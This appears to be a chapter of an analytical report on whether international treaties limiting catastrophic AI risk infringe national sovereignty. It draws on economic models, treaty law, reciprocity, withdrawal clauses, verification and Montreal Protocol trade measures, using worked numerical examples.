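*National Sovereignty in an Interdependent World*, by the economists Bagwell and Staiger (2017), makes the most careful argument that a well-drafted treaty could avoid any loss of sovereignty. The paper is mainly about trade, but its model covers any effect that crosses borders, such as the depletion of a shared fishery or a rise in the world's temperature.

In their model, each of two governments chooses a set of policies, *i*. A government's success, *G*(*i*, *x*), depends on those policies and on *x*, the size of the shared effect. Each state's contribution, *g*, helps determine *x*. In the AI example, *x* would be the total risk of catastrophe and *g* the risk that a state's own laboratories create.

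Bagwell and Staiger then define sovereignty by what a state controls without a treaty. A government has "sole authority" over a choice if its payoff from that choice does not depend on what foreigners do. These choices, together with the choice of domestic institutions, are the country's internal affairs, and all other choices are its external affairs. A treaty violates sovereignty if it includes commitments on a government's internal affairs or changes the government's decisions about them.

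To apply the definition, they split a government's decision into two steps:

1. For a given contribution *g* and a given total *x*, the government picks the policies that suit it best. With both fixed, foreigners cannot affect how well it does, so this is an internal affair.
2. The government chooses which *g* and *x* to aim for. Here its success depends on the other state's policies, so this is an external affair.

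From this they prove that a treaty that fixes only the contributions and the total can reach any efficient outcome the two states could have reached by negotiating over all their policies. It does so without violating either state's sovereignty. A joint limit of 2 percent is a treaty of this kind. A could meet it by licensing laboratories and B by nationalizing them, and neither would need the other's approval for its method.

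Treaties that dictate particular policies preserve much less sovereignty. Suppose a treaty capped only the number of chips in each country. A government that wanted to make up for the lost computing power might loosen its testing rules further than it otherwise would have, so the treaty would distort its decision on testing too. Bagwell and Staiger show that if a country's policies all interact in this way, and the treaty moves at least one policy in each country from where its government would have set it, the treaty generally violates sovereignty over at least as many policies as it leaves untouched.

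This advice is useful for drafters but hard to follow. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so a limit on risk, which best respects sovereignty on this definition, is also the hardest to check. This difficulty doesn't arise in the model, which assumes that states keep their commitments. The Ceiling Treaty follows the advice only in part, because it sets a limit on risk but requires one remedy, a halt to training. A version that let each government choose how to lower the estimated risk would follow the advice more closely.

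The definition also has strange consequences. A country too small to affect the total has sole authority over its own contribution, so a limit on that contribution violates its sovereignty. At the other extreme, if A were the only state with frontier AI, its policies would determine the whole risk. The danger to everyone on Earth would then count as A's internal affair, and no treaty could limit it without violating A's sovereignty. Bagwell and Staiger accept such results, saying that they chose one definition and reported its consequences instead of adjusting it until sovereignty and efficiency never conflicted. But the results suggest that "sole authority" in their sense is a poor guide to what a state is entitled to keep.

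A more important limitation for the sovereignty objection is that *G* depends on a country's policies and the size of the shared effect, but not on who decided the country's contribution. The model gives the same value to a limit that A's own parliament chose and an identical limit that A negotiated with B, so the result doesn't address the concerns of someone who cares about the difference.

### States that doubt the danger or expect to win

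A government that thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to accept the bargain. Suppose A's experts believe that the figures in the example are all a hundred times too high. By their estimate, the treaty would lower the total risk from about 0.2 percent to about 0.04 percent. Almost any benefit from the riskier program would outweigh that reduction.

Such doubts are often one-sided, though. A's government may trust its own laboratories and distrust B's. If it puts its own risk at 0.1 percent and B's at 10 percent, it faces a total risk of about 10.1 percent, and holding B to 2 percent would cut that total by about 8 percentage points. A's government therefore has good reason to accept a shared limit, even if it thinks its own laboratories do not need one.

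If A thinks that both programs are safe, the example doesn't answer its objection, because the numbers assume a danger that A denies. Only evidence about the systems could settle that disagreement. Bagwell and Staiger's definition would even support A, because it treats a government's own contribution as an internal affair if that government is indifferent to changes in *x*. Whether the treaty violates A's sovereignty would then depend partly on whether A's government worries about the danger, which is hard to accept if its worries are mistaken.

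A government may also accept that the danger is real but expect to win the race and then impose its own terms. It would get B's restraint without promising any of its own. The risk to its people depends on when it wins. Suppose A wins early, after each side has run only a 2 percent risk, then shuts down B's program and runs a further 2 percent risk alone. Its people face a total risk of about 6 percent, not much worse than the treaty's 4 percent, and A also gets to set the rules. If A wins late, after each side has run an 8 percent risk, the same further 2 percent brings the total to about 17 percent.

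A might also lose, and then B would impose its terms and A would have little say over either program. Both governments may expect to win, but they cannot both be right. A government that puts its chance of winning at 60 percent is accepting a 40 percent chance of the subordination that the sovereignty objection is supposed to prevent.

These replies should worry a government that merely hopes for a quick and safe victory, but they have little force against one with good grounds to expect it, since racing might give that government more control than restraint would. The example also counts only the risk of catastrophe, so it leaves out what a lead over its rival is worth to A, which depends on how much states care about rank.

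### Bonds that outlast their reasons

Even a government that is right to sign may leave its successors with a bad deal. Researchers might find a reliable way to make advanced AI safe, or B's program might collapse, and A would still be bound. Hathaway calls this the problem of time-inconsistent preferences. Treaty obligations survive a change of government, however radical. By her count, the 187 states that had some form of constitutional government when she wrote had adopted entirely new constitutions 261 times since 1960. The state bound by a treaty is therefore quite often very different from the one that consented to it.

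A state has little legal recourse if it wants to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw only if the parties did not foresee the change. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Progress in AI safety would probably not count as unforeseen, because everyone who negotiates such a treaty hopes for it.

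Hathaway's remedy is to write a right of withdrawal into the treaty. She argues that states must be able to leave, even if leaving has drawbacks. She also says that states which can revoke a grant of power remain free from external control "in any meaningful sense". That seems too strong, because if A withdraws and B responds by resuming its old program, A's people are back at 19 percent.

Easy exit also makes A's promise worth less to B, just as a record of withdrawals would. The Ceiling Treaty's one-year notice is a compromise between letting members leave and keeping their promises credible. Patrick mentions another device, the sunset clause, under which an arrangement lapses unless its members renew it, so those who want to keep it have to make the case for it.

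A limit on risk adapts better than a limit on chips or computing power. As systems become safer, the same 2 percent limit allows more and larger training runs without anyone having to amend the treaty. This works only if the inspectors update their methods and estimates as the evidence improves. Still, good drafting can deal with most of this objection.

### Voters who would rather decide for themselves

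Defenders of the democratic version of the sovereignty objection can grant that the treaty lowers the risk from 19 percent to 4 percent and still oppose it, because they think self-government is valuable in itself. A people may reasonably prefer to make its own decisions even when others would get better results. Few citizens of a former colony, for example, would invite the colonial administration back, even if they expected it to run the railways better.

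In a 1998 book that Bagwell and Staiger quote, Jeremy Rabkin, an American defender of national sovereignty, objects to international commitments that "distort or derange the normal workings of our own system". He warns that Americans, without a clear understanding of the proper limits, are letting international agreements and authorities determine more and more of their policies.

An AI treaty could disturb those workings in several ways. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but the House of Representatives, which votes on ordinary laws, has no vote. Legislators who do vote can seldom rewrite a text that other governments have already agreed to. A president might also use a treaty to get a policy that Congress would have refused. Hathaway cites research suggesting that governments turn to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) more readily when more people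 at home can block their legislation, because the IMF's conditions help them force the changes through. And citizens cannot vote out joint inspectors who judge badly.

Some of these complaints have domestic remedies. Hathaway proposes that the United States make more of its international agreements by a majority vote in both houses of Congress, as it makes ordinary laws. Congress can also pass a later statute that overrides a treaty in American courts. This gives voters the final say over domestic law, but the country would still be in breach of its promise to other states and would face the consequences.

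In *Sovereignty-Modern*, Jackson (2003) treats many arguments about sovereignty as arguments about which level of government should hold a particular power, which suggests a way to narrow the dispute. He accepts that some problems require action that no single state can carry out satisfactorily, but he criticizes international elites for assuming that "international is better" and warns that treaty-making can be seriously antidemocratic. On this approach, the parties to an AI treaty would set the shared limit together and leave everything else to national legislatures, including what AI is for and who may build it.

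Rabkin's supporters would still object to sharing the decision about the ceiling. The best reply is that when A's voters approve a program with a 10 percent chance of ruining both countries, they also impose that risk on the people of B, who have no vote in A. If people should decide for themselves, one electorate can hardly be entitled to decide for two. This undermines the claim that each country may set its own level of risk, but it does not show that a joint inspectorate should set it instead.

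Self-government also requires the country to survive. In the example, A's people have an 81 percent chance of avoiding ruin without the treaty and about a 96 percent chance with it. A voter who cares only about self-government should therefore accept the treaty unless sharing this one decision would take away more than about 16 percent of what she values in self-government (1 − 0.81 ÷ 0.96).

If the risks are smaller, a smaller loss of self-government is enough to justify refusing the treaty. If every risk in the example were a tenth as large, a voter should refuse once she put that loss above about 1.6 percent. Refusal by a voter who puts the loss above the threshold is consistent with the arithmetic, so the example gives her no reason to change her mind. Supporters of the treaty would have to persuade her that sharing this decision takes less from self-government than she thinks, or draft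 a treaty that takes less.

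## Reciprocity and conditional commitments

A treaty limits a state's sovereignty less if its commitments are conditional, so that the state's promise lapses when its rivals stop keeping theirs. Governments that guard their sovereignty can accept this more easily than most forms of enforcement, because it puts no authority above them. *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, starts from the premise that because world politics has no common government, whatever produces cooperation there "must be consistent with the principles of sovereignty and self-help".

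Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is the exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners, as when two states each scrap a hundred missiles. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, and a state deals with a group rather than one partner. *How to understand international society differently* quotes Keohane's definition, in which a state behaves well "in the interests of continuing satisfactory overall results for the group", without expecting repayment from the particular state it helps.

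Keohane thinks specific and diffuse reciprocity both have drawbacks. Specific reciprocity requires the partners to agree on what counts as equal, which is hard if A halts one very large training run and B halts five smaller ones. Diffuse reciprocity lets a member take the benefits for a long time while contributing little. The Chayeses' idea of good standing relies mostly on diffuse reciprocity. The United States and China have little general goodwill to draw on, so a condition that names the other side probably suits them better.

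### What the condition changes

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, joint restraint gave each state 3 and a race gave each 2. Now suppose a treaty takes effect only if both states sign it, and assume for the moment that both would keep it.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A does not sign** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A cannot lose by signing. If B signs too, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B refuses, A is not bound. The condition rules out the outcome in which A holds back alone, which is the concern of the security version of the sovereignty objection.

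A reciprocity condition is a weaker reply to the democratic version of the sovereignty objection. A voter in country A who dislikes sharing the decision with foreigners may dislike the condition itself, because whether the limit applies in A then depends on what country B does.

Complying with a treaty is also harder than signing it. Once the treaty is in force, the original dilemma returns, because either state could still do better by cheating. A conditional commitment therefore also needs a way for A to get out when B stops complying. Treaties have usually handled entry and exit in separate clauses.

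### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause delays a treaty's entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have joined. Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol on ozone set January 1, 1989 as the starting date, provided that at least eleven states or regional organizations had ratified by then, and that together they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Enough ratified in time, according to the copy of the treaty in the legal database Qanoon. Article 16 did not require any particular state to ratify, so a reluctant government could not keep the treaty from taking effect unless it and its allies accounted for more than a third of the 1986 consumption.

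The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025), from the organization set up to run the treaty (CTBTO), explains that these are the states that had nuclear research or power reactors when the treaty was negotiated. Nine have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it is still not in force.

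The drafters had a good reason for the list, since a test ban without the nuclear powers would have achieved little. But the list gave each named state a veto, including states that opposed the treaty from the start. A clause meant to answer the sovereignty objection can also provoke it, as in 1996, when India complained that the clause infringed its sovereignty by pressuring it to join a treaty it had rejected.

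Several of the nine also appear to be waiting for one another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has quoted the view that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Russia, which ratified in 2000, revoked its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States. In the table above, A gains nothing by signing if B does not, so even a small political drawback to ratifying is enough to make A wait as well.

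The ban has nevertheless had some effect. The Korea Times reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, counts over 2,000 test explosions since 1945 but fewer than a dozen in the last thirty years. This informal restraint is also conditional, and more fragile. On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such an accusation, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

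An AI treaty could set its threshold for entry into force as a share, as the Montreal Protocol did, but with only two leading states the drafters would have to choose the share carefully. Suppose that A has 60 percent of the world's computing power for frontier AI, B has 30 percent and all other states have 10 percent. With a threshold of two-thirds, the treaty could enter into force without B, because A and the other states have 70 percent between them. A would then be bound while B, the state it fears, was not. With a threshold of 75 percent, the treaty could not enter into force without both A and B, but no other state could block it. A and B would each have a veto, which seems unavoidable because neither would accept a treaty that could bind it without the other.

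### Suspension and withdrawal

If one state breaks a treaty, the others may be entitled to stop performing it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when. It applies only to a material breach, which means an improper repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. For a treaty between two states, the injured one may then suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part. For a treaty with more parties, there are three routes:

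- The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend it toward the state that broke it.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position.

The article's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for the last of these, and a treaty on AI risk would presumably qualify too. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

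The end of the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how this works between rivals. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile. In December 2018 it declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply, and in February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the charge, made its own accusations and also suspended the treaty, which ended that August. The right to suspend protected the United States from staying bound alone, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance. More than four years also passed between the accusation and the suspension, far longer than a state could wait if it feared a rival's secret training run.

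Withdrawal clauses are broader, because a state can use one without proving that anyone has broken the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of earlier agreements, including most of those in the table below. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) quotes the terms of the test ban. Where the table mentions extraordinary events, a state that wants to leave must judge that such events have jeopardized its "supreme interests".

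| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None | Japan |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
| New START (2010, now expired) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation |
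| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | None | United States, twice |

The withdrawal clause preserves a good deal of autonomy, because the leaving state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, and the danger need not come from its treaty partner. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

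The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, ended for all parties at the same time if one gave notice of withdrawal, so Japan's exit could not leave Britain and the United States bound. The Ceiling Treaty has no such term. If B cheats, A remains bound for a year after giving notice unless it can suspend its obligations sooner.

Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for AI, in case a state outside the agreement that has been well behind suddenly obtains enough chips to match the parties. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so parties that can leave in four months should be able to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites. It also gives the remaining parties little warning if one of the leading states withdraws. Finke accepts this drawback only because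 an outside state could catch up, and would recommend no withdrawal clause if every capable state had signed.

### Offers that invite a matching step

States can also make a conditional commitment without a treaty by holding back first and inviting a rival to follow. The difficulty, according to the abstract of *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, is that whoever moves first risks being exploited and so must trust the other side. During the Cold War, one such offer failed and another succeeded.

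Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could adequately verify a ban, and that American weapons still needed testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

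On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later, along with a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. Under these pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the two sides removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections. The lack of inspections was a drawback, as American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its commitments.

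The difference probably lies mainly in how much the United States had to give up. With the Warsaw Pact gone, the US Army had little use for nuclear artillery in Europe, and after the attempted coup in Moscow that August, Washington badly wanted Soviet warheads in safer hands. Bush's step was nearly worth taking even if nobody answered it. In 1985 the United States was being asked to give up something it still wanted. Relations were also far better by 1991, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. Congress did answer the second Soviet test halt by passing a testing moratorium in 1992, and the United States has not held an explosive nuclear test since.

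For AI, this suggests that offers work best on restrictions that each side would nearly accept alone, which are also the restrictions that least need a treaty. In the earlier numerical example, going first is a sacrifice for A only if A values the riskier program more than avoiding 7.2 percentage points of extra risk.

States can reduce the sacrifice by starting with small steps. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state should announce a series of modest concessions, carry each one out on schedule, and go further only if the rival responded. The United States and China might begin by exchanging reports of AI accidents, then admit visitors to one data center each, and only later limit the largest training runs. A state that cheats at any stage gains little and loses all the later stages. But the early stages restrain almost nothing, and AI may progress too fast for such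 a gradual approach.

### Conditions in proposals for AI

The proposals for AI add conditions that depend on the state of the science instead of a rival's conduct. Finke calls an event that would loosen a limit a "relaxation condition" and an event that would end the agreement a "termination condition". None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey defined the success that would end it. They dealt mainly with a state that wanted to leave early.

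Finke assumes that the NATO members and China have signed an agreement capping the computing power used to train an AI. Candidate conditions for raising the cap include a fixed date, approval by a council of experts, and a period without serious AI incidents. Developers could spend the final months before a fixed date preparing to race. Governments might disagree with the experts about which dangers matter, and would then see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Finke grades the candidates on how accurately they track the danger and how easily the parties could verify them, and none scores high on both.

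Finke recommends starting the cap at once and settling the conditions later. A new organization would have five years to propose them. If the parties could not agree on the proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This treats voters better than the Ceiling Treaty does, because one government can refuse to prolong the cap, whereas the treaty lets one government prevent the others from raising the ceiling. But the cap could end while the danger is as great as ever.

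The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research, while leaving people free to use current systems. It makes verification central because the parties do not trust one another. According to Finke, its conditions for ending the restrictions include a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. A government that signed could not know when the restrictions would end, because ending them requires scientific success that nobody can schedule.

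Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the terms include tracking chips, monitoring data centers, controlling training runs and auditing developers. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that each country could take the time it needs for safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead. This bargain is specific reciprocity, and it depends heavily on each side being able to see what the other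 is doing.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine an assurance that a state gives without requiring anything in return. They imagine that the United States is about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI and a rival, fearing for its survival, considers attacking first. The United States might prevent the attack by promising never to use its AI to threaten another country's existence. It could make breaking the promise more damaging to itself, for example by announcing it publicly, or take steps that would make such a threat difficult or impossible to carry out.

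Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to a credible promise. A loss that looks large today may look trivial to a country with overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could make the same promise and wait. Intentions may also change when officials are replaced or when the country nears dominance. They conclude that a credible promise would be very difficult if the lead were certain, but more feasible if rivals were unsure of both the lead and American intentions.

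The same obstacles weaken a conditional commitment. B's right to resume its program helps B only while it could still catch up. If A has pulled far enough ahead, releasing B from the treaty gives it very little, so B needs A to keep its promise at exactly the point where B can no longer respond effectively to a breach.

The wording of a condition can also defeat its purpose. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning resembles the security version of the sovereignty objection, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful.

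If two rivals both adopted this condition, their policies could never make both pause together, because at most one of them can have a significant lead over the other. In a close race, neither would pause. A promise to pause if the other does would allow a joint pause in a close race, if each could check on the other. The change shows that a one-sided promise may be worth little once competition becomes intense. It does not show that Anthropic would refuse a joint pause, since the company cannot make its rivals accept such a promise.

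### Checking whether the condition holds

A promise that depends on B's restraint is useful to A only if A can tell whether B is exercising restraint. Some proposed conditions cannot be checked in this way. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, which is presumably why such drafts limit the scale of training instead.

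Plan A relies on the same substitute, and the tools for checking it are far from ready. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. The project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist, yet its scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman adds that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

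Better algorithms could make shared limits on AI harder to verify. A commenter on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asked what would happen if researchers found a way to run superintelligent AI on very little hardware and both governments knew it. Each could then defect in secret, and counting chips would not reveal it. The commenter suggested that the deal might survive if both governments feared the technology enough to leave it alone even when nobody could catch them, but noted that this takes far more conviction than signing the deal.

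Where inspection is possible, a third-party trigger can help. Under the Ceiling Treaty, for example, a finding by the joint inspectorate, but not a rival's accusation alone, could release the other parties from their obligations. This would make it harder to invent a breach as an excuse for leaving. When Russia suspended New START, it alleged that the United States was not complying, and no neutral body had the authority to rule on the claim. However, a trigger gives the inspectorate still more authority, which defenders of sovereignty will dislike. A government that believes its survival is at stake is also unlikely to wait for a ruling, so the drafters would probably have to keep a clause on supreme interests too.

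### Answering a breach without racing

If B cheats and A responds by racing again, A makes its own people less safe, as well as B's. In the earlier example, B's cheating raises the total risk from about 4 percent to 11.8 percent, and A's return to its old program then raises it to 19 percent.

Retaliation often hurts the state that retaliates. Keohane quotes a head of the world trade regime who argued in 1984 that it makes no economic sense for a country to answer foreign trade barriers by adding inefficiency at home. Keohane replies that threatening to retaliate may still be politically prudent if it induces others to open their markets. But a country can later remove its own trade barriers, while nobody can reverse an AI catastrophe.

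Keohane also notes that reciprocity may be impossible if one side is unwilling to behave as the other does. After Shiite gunmen hijacked an American airliner in 1985, many people would have thought it wrong for the United States to seize innocent Shiites in return. A government that signed the Ceiling Treaty out of real fear of AI would have a similar reluctance to resume dangerous training, and B might count on it. (Whether the threat to resume is credible depends on the sizes of the risks and rewards, which the two-country model below examines.)

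The treaty could instead attach a different penalty to a breach. Article 60 allows states to suspend a treaty in part, so A could keep its own limit on training and stop giving B access to inspectors' findings. The parties could also agree on economic penalties in advance. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return thirty days after a participant reported serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China reject their legality. The procedure penalized Iran without requiring other states to break nuclear limits in return. The United States and China would have to accept a similar procedure against themselves, which would be difficult because both are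 used to having a veto.

Other proposed penalties are harsher. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher discusses sanctions and destroying a violator's infrastructure. Bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so that threat is most believable against weak states, which are the least likely to have such a data center. Finke mentions a quieter option, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware and can halt it by withholding them. This would let A stop B's training without resuming its own, but it would also let a foreign government switch off A's data centers, a much larger loss of authority than anything in the Ceiling Treaty.

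All these penalties apply to parties that break their commitments, so a state can avoid them by never signing. The Montreal Protocol dealt with that problem by restricting trade with non-parties.

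## Trade measures against states that stay out

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop buying ozone-depleting chemicals from states outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise refuse to trade in chips, cloud computing or AI products with states that reject the limit. Such measures can keep the restricted activity from moving to states outside the treaty, take away the profit of staying out, and make joining worthwhile once enough other states have joined.

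### Leakage and the profit of staying out

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves from a treaty's parties to non-parties. If the parties to the Ceiling Treaty halt ten dangerous training runs in a year, and developers repeat four of them in non-party states, the leakage is 40 percent. The prospect of leakage deters states from joining, because they would lose an industry and still face part of the danger. The economist Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives concern about leakage as one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

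Leakage varies widely between industries. Slides from FERDI, a French foundation for development research, list leakage estimates of 0.5 to 25 percent for iron and steel and 40 to 70 percent for cement, at a European carbon price of €20 a ton. AI training may move more easily than either, since a developer can rent computers in another country without sending anyone there.

Developers elsewhere would eventually undermine even a pact between the two leading states. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making anyone else stop, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

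Barrett distinguishes trade measures that offset leakage from those meant to deter governments from staying out. To offset leakage, a country with a carbon price taxes imports by the amount a domestic producer would have paid for the same emissions, and refunds its own exporters. Foreign producers then gain no advantage from lax rules at home, but their governments still enjoy a safer climate that other countries pay for. A measure meant to deter can be much cruder, because nobody has to carry out the threat if it works.

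### How membership tips

Suppose there are ten equal states, each trading with the other nine. Joining the treaty costs a state 4, the value of the AI development it gives up. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, so an outsider loses 1 for every member. (The example leaves out the benefit of lower risk, because a state gets most of that whether it joins or not.)

| Members already | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
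|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Stay out |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Join |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

Once five states have joined, a sixth does better inside, and its entry makes staying out worse for the other four, so they should all follow. But if only two or three have joined, those members do better to leave. The example therefore has two stable results, one with every state in and one with none. Lay (2008), in a study of trade and climate policy for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise argues that, once enough states take part, trade restrictions can bring in reluctant ones by threatening them with a loss of business.

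A minimum participation clause can protect a treaty's founders while the group is too small for the threat of trade exclusion to hold it together. If six members are enough, the treaty takes effect only when six states have joined, and none of them has to accept its limits before then. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold worked this way.

A trade ban also hurts the states that impose it, however. If a state that joins must also give up trade worth 1 with each state still outside, the tipping point rises from five members to seven.

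For AI, the least realistic assumption is that a state's loss from joining stays the same however many others join. That may be roughly true for a state with no frontier laboratories. But a state that could win the race gives up more by joining each time another rival agrees to hold back, because it would face fewer competitors if it stayed out. If its loss from joining starts at 4 and rises by 1 with each member, while its loss from exclusion also rises by 1, joining is always worse by 4 and the state stays out however many others join.

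### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

Article 4 of the protocol contains the trade rules, which the parties tightened after 1987. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both the original 1987 text and the amended version under the title *Article 4*. The table gives the rules for the chemicals the treaty covered from the start, which were the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the halons used in fire extinguishers.

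| Trade with non-parties | 1987 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of entry into force | Ban from January 1, 1990 |
| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from January 1, 1993, for developing-country parties | Ban from January 1, 1993, for every party |
| Imports of products containing them | List within three years, then a ban within a year of the list taking effect | List by January 1, 1992, then a ban within a year of the list taking effect |
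| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | Decide by January 1, 1994, whether a ban is feasible |

Parties also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making and using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, loans or insurance for exporting equipment that would help a non-party produce them. As they brought more chemicals under the treaty, they extended the bans, for example to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) from 2004.

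Two further clauses matter for sovereignty. A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so a government cannot join the treaty, refuse an amendment and go on trading as before. The parties may exempt a non-party if they find that it fully complies and it reports its data. A government that does not want to be legally bound can therefore keep its market by following the treaty's limits without joining, although it still gives up some freedom to act.

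The rule on products made with the chemicals never became a ban. Manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards, for instance, and the solvent left no useful trace on the finished board. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties found a ban on such products not feasible "at this stage" and asked their technical panel to keep the question under review. InforMEA's *Decision V/17* (1993) dates the decision to November 19, 1993.

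The protocol also guarded against leakage. Barrett points out that it capped both each party's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A party therefore could not close its factories and buy the chemicals abroad. The Ceiling Treaty does not cap consumption, so a party could halt a training run at home and rent the finished system from a company in a non-party.

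### Did the trade rules bring states in?

About thirty states had ratified the Montreal Protocol when it took effect in 1989. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, which no earlier UN treaty had achieved.

Barrett calls the trade restriction the treaty's main incentive for joining and complying. He argues that the threat was credible because parties would gain from carrying it out, since the restrictions would also prevent leakage. He also says the parties never had to impose them. This can't be quite literally true, since the European Community wrote the bans into its own regulations, but few states stayed outside long enough to suffer much.

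Other explanations give more weight to cheap substitutes and compensation, and Barrett himself provides much of the evidence for them. Ozone loss threatened every country with more deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals that caused it cost relatively little. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make and sell the new ones. From 1990 the Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, compensated developing countries for the cost of complying, and it had received $2.27 billion from governments by July 2007.

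The dates fit both accounts. China and India had asked for financial help, and each joined only after the parties had agreed to create the fund. South Korea is better evidence that the trade rules had an effect. It had been expanding its CFC production and depended heavily on exporting electronics and cars to countries that were already parties.

In the ten-state example, trade bans raise the cost of staying out, while substitutes and funding lower the cost of joining. If a fund paid half the cost of joining, reducing it from 4 to 2, joining would be worthwhile with three members instead of five. The record is therefore compatible with both explanations, but it is hard to say how well the bans would have worked by themselves. A government that halts a frontier training run has no cheap substitute for it, so an AI treaty would have to rely more heavily on exclusion than the ozone treaty did.

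### Chemical weapons and climate clubs

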